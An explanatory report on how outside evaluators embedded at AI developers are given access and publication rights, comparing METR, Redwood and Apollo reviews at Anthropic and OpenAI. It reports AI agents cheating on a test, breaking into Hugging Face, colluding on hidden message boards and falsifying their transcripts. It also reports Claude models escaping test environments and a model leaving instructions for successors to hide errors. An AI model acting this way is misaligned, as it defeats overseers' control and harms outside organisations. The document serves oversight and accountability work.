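# What embedded AI evaluators may see and report: access, disclosure and protection against suppression

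## What is an embedded evaluator, and which rules are missing?

An embedded evaluator works for an outside body but assesses an AI company's models and safety practices from inside the company. The company provides a desk, a login and staff to question, so the evaluator can check claims that outsiders would otherwise have to take on trust. The role barely existed before autumn 2026. That September, Anthropic, which makes Claude, committed to admitting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, promised to do the same. By November, outside teams had begun work at Anthropic and signed agreements with OpenAI.

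Both companies are developers, meaning companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day. There is no agreed standard yet for what an evaluator inside a developer may see, who must receive the findings, or what the developer may cut from a report before publication.

### Who evaluates, and from where

An AI evaluation is a structured attempt to find out what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether the safeguards around it hold. In the simplest kind, the evaluator gives the model a few hundred tasks, such as programming problems, and counts the successes.

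Much evaluation is less tidy than that. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had roughly reached the limits the company had set in advance for ruling out a more worrying level of ability, at which a model could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic instead relied on a survey of 16 of its own employees. The conclusion was that the model probably fell short of that level, though the company admitted some uncertainty, as Transformer's *Going in blind* reported. Outsiders can rerun an exam, but to judge this survey they would need to know who the 16 employees were, what question they answered and how their answers split.

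An internal evaluator is a developer's employee whose job is to assess its models or safety practices. For example, Anthropic (2025) asked its Alignment Stress-Testing team to review a risk report, which is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Internal evaluators tend to see a lot and know where to look, but they are judging their own employer's product.

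At the other end, an outsider tests the model through an interface. The outsider might be an academic group, or a firm that gets a few weeks with a model before launch, and sends requests over much the same connection that a paying customer uses. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, an outside researcher can report how a model performed, while an embedded one could follow its development and look into the decisions behind its behaviour. The embedded evaluator is therefore supposed to have something close to the internal evaluator's access and the outsider's independence, and most disputes about the role concern how much of each the contract allows.

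### Black, grey and white boxes

Researchers describe access to a model by how much of its inner workings a tester can see. For example, when a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the level of access determines how much the tester can see of the process that produced the refusal.

With black-box access, the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. If she types a request and the model refuses, she learns only that it refuses that request in that wording.

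White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its answers) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a request). With these she can look for signs that the model internally registers the request as a test. If it does, the refusal is poor evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't register a request as a test.

Grey-box access covers everything between black-box and white-box access, and varies widely. For example, the developer might switch off a separate filter that screens requests before they reach the model. If the model then complies with a request that was previously refused, the refusal came from the filter.

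All of this concerns only the model. Employee-level access, the central term in the 2026 pledges, instead means access to systems, documents and staff comparable to that of an employee doing similar work. A tester with a full copy of a model's weights could still not know whether the developer ignored a warning during training, because the evidence would be in messages, logs and people's memories. An evaluator working inside the company might be able to read every internal memo but not be allowed to examine the model's internals.

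### Seeing, concluding, publishing

Besides access, an evaluator needs the power to reach a conclusion and the power to publish it. A contract can grant any of these powers without the others.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model cheated on its tasks during training. She reads the logs and finds that it did, repeatedly. If her agreement with the developer covers only whether the model can write malicious software, she has no mandate to draw conclusions about the cheating. If the agreement does cover cheating but gives the developer editorial control (the power to approve, alter or block what an evaluator publishes), the public may never read her conclusion. A blogger who experiments with the released model can publish without the developer's approval, but he has no access to the logs.

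Existing terms already divide the powers this way. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the terms for Apollo Research, one of the groups that signed with OpenAI in November 2026. Apollo may talk to OpenAI's employees but may publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, recently assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. Tom's Guide noted that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and that METR approved the final text. In effect, Anthropic and METR shared the power to publish.

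### From trial access to a desk in the office

In July 2023 Amodei (2023), the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that his company had "submitted its models to independent evaluators". That was true, but the evaluators had limited access. METR later said that non-disclosure agreements had covered all its early work with developers, and that it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. Someone who read that a third party had tested a model could not have known how limited the test was.

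In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models. Both relaxed some of their models' usual safeguards because these would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. This gave each company slightly more than black-box access to the other's models. The two companies are competitors, and no independent party was involved.

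The risk report that Anthropic finished in October 2025 is closer to what followed. It assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4, meaning actions that conflict with its developer's intentions. Anthropic published its internal team's review alongside one from METR, and called the exercise "a pilot of a potential future accountability process". METR, an outside body, reviewed the developer's whole argument, whereas earlier testers had mostly probed a model. Anthropic also redacted some of the text before publication.

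By June 2026, Amodei was calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency able to block or withdraw a model, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. He compared this oversight to the technical inspections an aircraft must pass, in which the inspector looks at a finished product.

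In July, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. The agents were running inside OpenAI, and no customer was using them. Tom's Guide reported that OpenAI later found their tendency to compromise infrastructure was more than 100 times lower when they ran with the ordinary ChatGPT setup. If that figure is right, an outsider testing the public product would very likely have missed the problem. This is probably the best single argument for placing evaluators inside AI companies, although it relies on OpenAI's own figure.

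### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His two reasons were the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in building its successors. The first step of his plan was for every frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", with METR as his example of a suitable body. The evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments, report incidents" and help to assess alignment (whether a model's behaviour follows the goals and limits its developer intended) in both training processes and finished models. Anthropic took on this step at once, without waiting for anyone else.

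Amodei acknowledged that the company's own documents were not enough. Anthropic's published reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, picked out that sentence as the most important in the essay for her purposes. Amodei also pointed to a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. The comparison is a bit generous to his proposal, because a bank supervisor answers to a regulator, while an embedded evaluator comes in on the developer's invitation.

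The pledge is fairly concrete about access. Evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and "permissions mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have", as quoted in International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i test sui suoi LLM a valutatori esterni* reports that evaluators could publish their reports without Anthropic's editorial control, and that Anthropic could not black out a conclusion merely because it was unfavourable. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* described the access as permanent, but Amodei used the weaker word "ongoing".

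Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, he called a commitment to "independent evaluators with employee-like access" a great idea and added "we will do the same". His statement covers access but not publication. "The same" might include Amodei's terms on editorial control, or it might mean only that OpenAI would give evaluators access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", which doesn't commit his company to anything specific.

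### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and sets out four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outsider also checks it, and a board committee oversees all of this.

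In the text published in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, the clause on outsiders commits each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is a narrower task than the one Amodei described, because the clause does not cover whether the intended controls are sufficient.

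The four layers also include no terms on which systems, records or staff the outsider can access. The word "embedded" does not appear in them, so an auditor who visits for two weeks a year could arguably satisfy the clause. Reports go to the board committee, and the layers include no public reporting, although the signatories name public confidence as one of their aims.

### What remains open

Anthropic has acknowledged that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are unsettled, according to Tom's Guide. The word "employee" leaves the level of access unclear, because a lawyer, a salesperson and an engineer who trains models all work for a developer but can open very different files. Amodei's comparison with risk assessment teams is more specific, and it is the most useful phrase in any of the three commitments. But an evaluator with the same permissions as a developer's risk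 staff will not see anything the developer keeps from that staff, and the word "mostly" allows further exceptions.

Reporting is defined even more vaguely. The phrase "report incidents" doesn't specify a recipient, and it matters a lot whether an evaluator who finds something alarming goes to a manager, the board, a government office or the newspapers. The Accord names the board committee as the recipient, but none of the four layers provides for reporting to anyone outside the company. A statute may separately require it.

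A ban on removing findings from publications because they are unfavourable is worth having, but it is hard to enforce because outsiders can't easily tell why a developer removed something. Developers have legitimate secrets, such as security details, and a developer that dislikes a paragraph can often find something confidential in it. Somebody has to decide whether a particular deletion was justified, and an evaluator who disagrees needs at least the right to tell readers so.

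Because there are several loose commitments with different wording, a developer can point to whichever it has met. OpenAI has already presented its November agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's promise. thezvi considers the claim about the Accord plausible but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman pledged.

It is also unclear who will write the missing rules. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories set up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. They agreed to meet regularly and draw up standards themselves, so for now the companies under evaluation are responsible for drafting the rules. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) considers this move towards self-regulation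 positive in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) has since gone beyond self-regulation, listing embedded evaluators among five principles he wants legislators to put into law.

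## What were evaluators allowed to see and publish in the reviews completed so far?

Evaluators and developers have had no standard to follow, so they have negotiated new terms for each review. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published four kinds of review that went beyond testing a finished model, two of them with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. In the earliest, METR worked mostly from documents the developer sent. By the summer of 2026, its staff were working in a developer's office and reading internal code. Evaluators' control over publication didn't increase along with their access, and the public arguably learned least from the review in which evaluators had the deepest access to a developer's systems.

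### Anthropic's risk reports

The first review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic sent a small team at METR a draft of the risk report it finished that October. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, which it defined as misaligned actions that help to bring about a later catastrophe. Anthropic had chosen the subject and written the argument, and METR's job was to judge whether the argument was sound. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out ten weeks after the review began.

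The team received the report with and without Anthropic's redactions, and a draft of the internal team's review. It also saw samples of data from earlier alignment tests and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule that Opus 4 fell below one of the company's danger thresholds. METR also drew on measurements of both models' abilities that it had previously made for other purposes.

METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, covering points that the documents left open. One was that Anthropic had shared everything it knew that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers. It then asked to interview some employees who hadn't read them, so that it could compare their accounts with the company's. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and allowed METR to contact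 them and other staff privately. By publication METR had completed only one interview, which found no substantial inconsistency. One interview is a weak check, although it would be easy to do more.

The checklist did lead to one correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it gives an answer. This matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may stop writing them down, and anyone who reads its reasoning will then be falsely reassured. METR asked for details, which an outsider with only the published text could hardly have known to do. Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

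Anthropic also responded to METR's other requests, but METR couldn't check everything it received. For instance, it couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computation had gone into one model than another. It also couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

A mutual nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic review METR's text before publication. The two sides agreed informally that Anthropic would use this review only to catch leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes. METR was also free to comment publicly on Anthropic's cuts to its own report, and judged them small and justified on balance. METR agreed that the risk was low. These terms were fairly good, but the contract itself did not limit Anthropic's power to edit METR's text.

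METR has since published four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in March, May, October and November 2026. The May review (METR, 2026), again based partly on non-public material, is the most useful for judging METR's freedom to criticise. It concluded that the risk report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6, the model at the centre of the 16-person staff survey, posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR later issued an updated version of the review and explained the differences in an appendix. Anthropic evidently didn't end the relationship over the review, because METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report that autumn.

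### One assessment of four developers

In a broader review, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to let METR assess the AI agents they were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust against attempts to stop it.

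Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw chains of thought. Developers usually show outsiders only a summary of this reasoning, if anything. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR's summary of the exercise gives no staff numbers. There was no settled list of what a company had to hand over, and METR wrote afterwards that future assessments need clearer standards on this.

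METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report without the others. No company had the right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements that had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. The companies received a courtesy draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

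The companies could, however, redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about a cut only if it considered the cut highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The report opens with a redaction statement, which is an evaluator's published account of whether anything important to its conclusions was removed. In it, METR declared that nothing important was missing apart from the cuts marked in the text. METR admitted that this judgement was subjective, and that some interesting details supporting its main claims had been removed without notice.

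METR also let any participating company withdraw, for any reason, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not mention that the company had taken part. If a fifth developer had joined in February, read METR's private report on its agents, disliked it and left, the published report would still list the same four participants. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers couldn't tell if it had, and the company with the worst private report would have had the most reason to leave. The option also gave each company leverage, because it could still withdraw while negotiating with METR over disclosure.

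METR wrote that its dependence on good relationships with developers had influenced the design of the pilot, including the exit option, as well as smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary good practice. Avoiding comparisons is a greater loss to readers, because a legislator or a large customer would want to know which of four developers watches its agents least carefully. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

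### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI announced that METR would help with a third-party assessment of "the model behavior observed during the incident", The Decoder reported. That wording already left out OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI and METR agreed terms on 29 July, and work began that evening.

The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The plan was a single two-day visit at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and for 15 and 16 August.

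The agreement limited them to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did this change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the misbehaviour?

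OpenAI asked for the last of these. The other six closely resembled questions in a proposal for incident investigations that METR had published the day before the agreement. The scope excluded the proposal's questions about whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs.

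OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the team read came from the final week. By OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise the company's infrastructure after 13 July. The evaluators could therefore describe one week in detail but couldn't say how typical it was. Their main finding was that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, communicated on a shared message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

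The evaluators never got to use the unreleased research model that accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either, so the employee-level access that Altman later promised would not have let the evaluators run it. They could read what the model had done, but they couldn't give it a slightly different task to see whether it would do the same again.

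#### How much was missing from the records

The evaluators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI supplied records at their request, so they had to work out how much they weren't seeing. During the first visit they received about 80 transcripts, which log what an agent did and how it reasoned, and then about 200 more. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The full file of messages from the agents' board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the evaluators wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

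On 3 August the evaluators sent OpenAI a proposal for fuller records, but said they were willing to proceed without them if the report described the gap. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying it would need substantially more time to assemble everything.

On the second visit, the team measured how much was missing from the transcripts. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

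OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which it had already shared. This time OpenAI selected them with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The evaluators sampled another 100 messages, found the exact action behind 93 of them and believed they had identified the agent behind six more. Most of the transcripts still lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and the team estimated that it had a bit over 90% of what happened on the board. Over 7% of the transcripts also contained passages that agents had falsified. As far as the team could tell, all of these passages were small and obvious. The team learned only on its third visit that these attempts at falsification had succeeded.

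The developer had selected the records in a way that probably seemed sensible, but the selection left out most of the relevant activity. The evaluators discovered this by checking the records against a second source, the message file. If they had left after the two planned days, they would have published a much weaker report, although they would have told readers about the weakness.

#### Letting an AI model read the evidence

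The final set contained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). This was too much for three people to read in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on this same OpenAI model. OpenAI provided the usage for free, and the team estimated that it was worth about $400,000 in credits.

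The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the humans didn't catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data while making a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, so METR warned that its account might be too charitable. METR didn't notice the model lying in its analysis but couldn't rule it out. The team ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts but didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of them.

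METR answers that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. This is surely true, but the time limit was one of the terms of the investigation, and a longer stay would have allowed more checking by hand. Using another company's model might also have lowered the risk that the AI reading the transcripts was biased in favour of the agents in them, though it would have meant showing OpenAI's transcripts to a competitor's system.

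#### Cuts and changes of tone

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the evaluators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the evaluators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. In its redaction statement, METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond the cuts noted in the text.

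OpenAI sent comments or cuts on four occasions in August. In response, the team corrected errors and also edited for "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". METR had specifically denied changing its tone during Anthropic's publication review in 2025, so the Hugging Face report is a step back on this point. Evaluators can count and describe redactions, but a redaction statement doesn't cover softened sentences, which leave no visible mark.

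METR again disclosed that working relationships had influenced its report. The team knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and this affected its judgment while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stood by its substantive claims. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. That report drew partly on the team's findings, but the evaluators had not seen it beforehand and had no mandate to check it.

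### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitoring system

While that investigation was under way, METR and Redwood also each had one researcher testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour. This pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August. In a similar earlier exercise, one METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the company's internal monitoring and security systems. METR published the result in March.

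The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site. They examined the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July or earlier, although OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI later told them that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they announced the results on 22 October.

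OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, which was all that METR and Redwood had agreed to publish, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. The Straits Times noted that the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions, although they had been able to in some earlier work. Readers of the October summary therefore can't rely on the assurance METR gave for the Hugging Face report, that nothing important was left out without notice.

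There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy, since a detailed public account of weaknesses in a monitoring system could help someone exploit them. The evaluators also said they had not intended the pilot to provide full public transparency, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relayed a CNBC report. If the aim was to help OpenAI repair its monitoring, a long private report served it well. But keeping a vulnerability secret doesn't require hiding whether the developer cut something. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

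### The argument over independence

METR describes this work as independent, and its *Progress Report* (2026) called the Frontier Risk Report the "most rigorous independent assessment" yet of catastrophic risks from developing AI. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but it does accept access and free model usage from companies. It defends the Hugging Face investigation by pointing out that OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, made staff available during an unusually busy period and twice let the team return for more. The evaluators spoke with nine researchers in some depth. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood's account of the work, Greenblatt (2026) said that this sharing of data and access to staff set "an excellent precedent".

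Critics of the investigation dispute that it was independent. OpenAI chose the dates, had to agree to the questions, supplied the records and could cut text from the report. It could also decline to invite anyone after the next incident, which gave the evaluators a reason to be gentle even where OpenAI cut nothing. These critics argue that no other industry would call such a report independent, and that OpenAI gets credit for outside scrutiny at little risk. One proposed the standard of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes without needing an airline's invitation. Others were glad that OpenAI had let anyone in, but thought the team was far too small and objected to using a model from the incident to analyse it.

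A reader who commented on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report attributed the problem to bargaining power: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Money seems to be a smaller part of it, because donors can replace cash and the $400,000 in free usage is small compared with the roughly $71 million in funding commitments that METR announced in August 2026. Evaluators still need a developer's permission to read its internal records.

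The two sides hardly disagree about the facts, most of which the critics learned from METR's own disclosures. The critics are right about the terms. An investigation is not as independent as a crash investigation if the company being investigated sets the dates and can redact the findings.

What the evaluators reported still deserves a good deal of trust. They found a large gap in OpenAI's records and got the company to fill most of it, and three months earlier METR had publicly rejected a central argument of another developer. Readers can infer much less from the evaluators' silence on a subject, because the subject may have been out of scope, or OpenAI may have cut a detail that METR judged unimportant. For example, the investigation gives no independent reason to think that OpenAI handled the incident well or badly.

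### The terms compared

The table uses METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, because its terms are the best documented of the five.

| | Anthropic risk report (October 2025) | Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | Hugging Face investigation (August 2026) | OpenAI monitoring pilot (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People and time** | Small METR team, about ten weeks | One-month assessment window; no staff count in METR's summary | Three people, six days on site | Two people, three weeks |
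| **Models** | Results of METR's earlier tests | Most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought | GPT-5.6 Sol, for analysis | Subject was a monitoring system |
| **Records and staff** | Unredacted report, internal review, test data; one checklist interview | Non-public information on abilities, internal use and monitoring | About 1,300 transcripts and the message file; nine researchers | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff |
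| **Limits on access** | No direct check of computation estimates | No settled list of what companies must share | No use of the main model; no direct search of OpenAI's systems | Escorted work on devices that stayed on site |
| **Scope** | Anthropic's own argument | Designed by METR, with four companies taking part | Seven agreed questions; OpenAI set the dates | Monitoring system as of 21 July or earlier |
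| **Developer's power over the text** | Review before publication; Anthropic made no changes | Redaction of its own information and silent exit, but no right to approve the report | Redaction of non-public information, except broad scope and terms | Redaction of sensitive information; full report stayed private |
| **What readers learn about cuts** | METR's public comments on cuts to Anthropic's report | Redaction statement | Redaction statement, with some cuts marked in the text | Evaluators could not disclose cuts independently |

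## What do the agreements signed in late 2026 allow?

In October 2026 the developers and evaluators had to turn the September pledges into contracts, and they soon disagreed about publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. That seemed inconsistent with Amodei's September pledge on editorial control, and with OpenAI's statement days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

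The companies were worried about trade secrets and wanted measures against leaks, because an evaluator working inside a developer learns a lot about how it trains its models and could take that knowledge to a rival. But the information a company most wants to protect can also be the information that shows how risky a model is, according to a person who knew of past dealings with the developers. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a new training method makes a model more likely to hide its mistakes. The evidence for that conclusion is the method itself, which a competitor would like to copy.

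One person said the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had evolved by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that it was not accurate to say it sought significant control in all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got used to working together.

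OpenAI answered that it was not seeking to approve the full text of anyone's report. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. OpenAI had departed from that practice in the monitoring pilot.

A developer can control a report without having the right to approve it. Reuters saw a contract, of a kind developers already use with some evaluators, that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer also decides what is confidential, it can remove most of what makes a report worth reading, even if the evaluator formally controls the rest. It therefore matters which information the final agreements let a company cut and what they let the evaluator tell readers about the cuts.

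### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers with different rights to publish.

Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biosafety, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and may publish without approval. Those in the top tier get access close to that of Anthropic's employees, and METR was the only evaluator in it when Anthropic announced the system.

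Anthropic has kept the most control over the evaluators with the least access. This fits its statement to Reuters that new firms have to establish a relationship first. Protecting secrets alone would not explain it well, because an evaluator doing a narrow review has fewer secrets to leak. In biology there may be another reason, since a detailed account of how a model helps with dangerous pathogens could be dangerous to publish.

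The tiers also make the phrase "embedded evaluator" less informative. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, although Accenture and Anthropic already had commercial ties. What Faculty could see and how it would report were still under discussion. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier in mid-October, so Faculty was either in a lower tier or not yet assigned one. Readers of any future Faculty report should check whether Anthropic had the right to approve it.

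### What METR can reach and publish at Anthropic

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools and systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that this access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, which is close to what Amodei pledged. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR had completed one interview by the time the 2025 review was published, so ordinary conversation with staff could be a large improvement, though it depends on employees wanting to talk.

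METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, a much wider remit than it had in the Hugging Face investigation. The right to publish on incidents may be tested early, because Tom's Guide reported in October that METR was investigating cases in which Claude models had got out of test environments that Anthropic meant to be sealed and into the real systems of outside organisations.

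Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications. It may ask METR to remove only information in a few narrowly defined categories, including customer data, material covered by attorney-client privilege, and certain details of model architecture. Both news reports give these as examples, so the contract may list others.

A fixed list is still a big change from the Hugging Face terms, which let OpenAI cut almost anything non-public. With a list, Anthropic can't remove a passage about a manager who ignored a warning just because the episode isn't public.

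Legal privilege is probably the category that deserves the most scrutiny, because it sounds narrow but could cover much of the best evidence about an incident. After something goes wrong, a company can have its lawyers run an internal investigation and may then claim that the resulting documents are privileged.

METR may also say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information itself. Anthropic therefore knows when it requests a redaction that METR can publicly disagree.

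Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs quickly criticized the size of the team, telling Global Security Mag that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that Anthropic's comparison with bank supervisors works against the company, because large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. He also said that employee-level access brings an employee's volume of documents, so six people who read all of it while designing their own tests would spend most of their time keeping up. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, was much more positive and said companies rarely grant such access voluntarily.

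Krell is right that something will go unreviewed, and METR will have to tell readers what it did not review. But three people found a serious gap in OpenAI's records in six days, so six people who can look things up themselves should be able to do considerably more.

It is too early to judge the new access by its results. METR published the first of its two autumn reviews of Anthropic's risk report only five days after Anthropic announced the access, so that review is probably a poor guide to what the access makes possible.

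### OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In the same week California sued the company, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI promised "deep access" to resources such as source code, training data, monitoring systems, discussions with staff, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), "based on what each evaluation needs". Each of the four organisations has its own scope and gets only the resources that go with it.

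The agreement with Apollo is the best documented. Apollo is to have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's models are capable of subversion, OpenAI's term for covertly working against their developer's intentions. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reported that the start date was not yet known. The concern about subversion has some basis in experience, since The Geek also reported OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions during training for later versions of itself to hide errors and unwanted behaviour from users.

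The assessment covers four claims, which thezvi reproduces from OpenAI's announcement:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Six weeks before the agreement, Apollo Research's own *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed a matching design, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. This has a clear advantage over a general inspection because a specific claim can be proved wrong. For example, a single attempt at subversion during internal use would refute the third claim.

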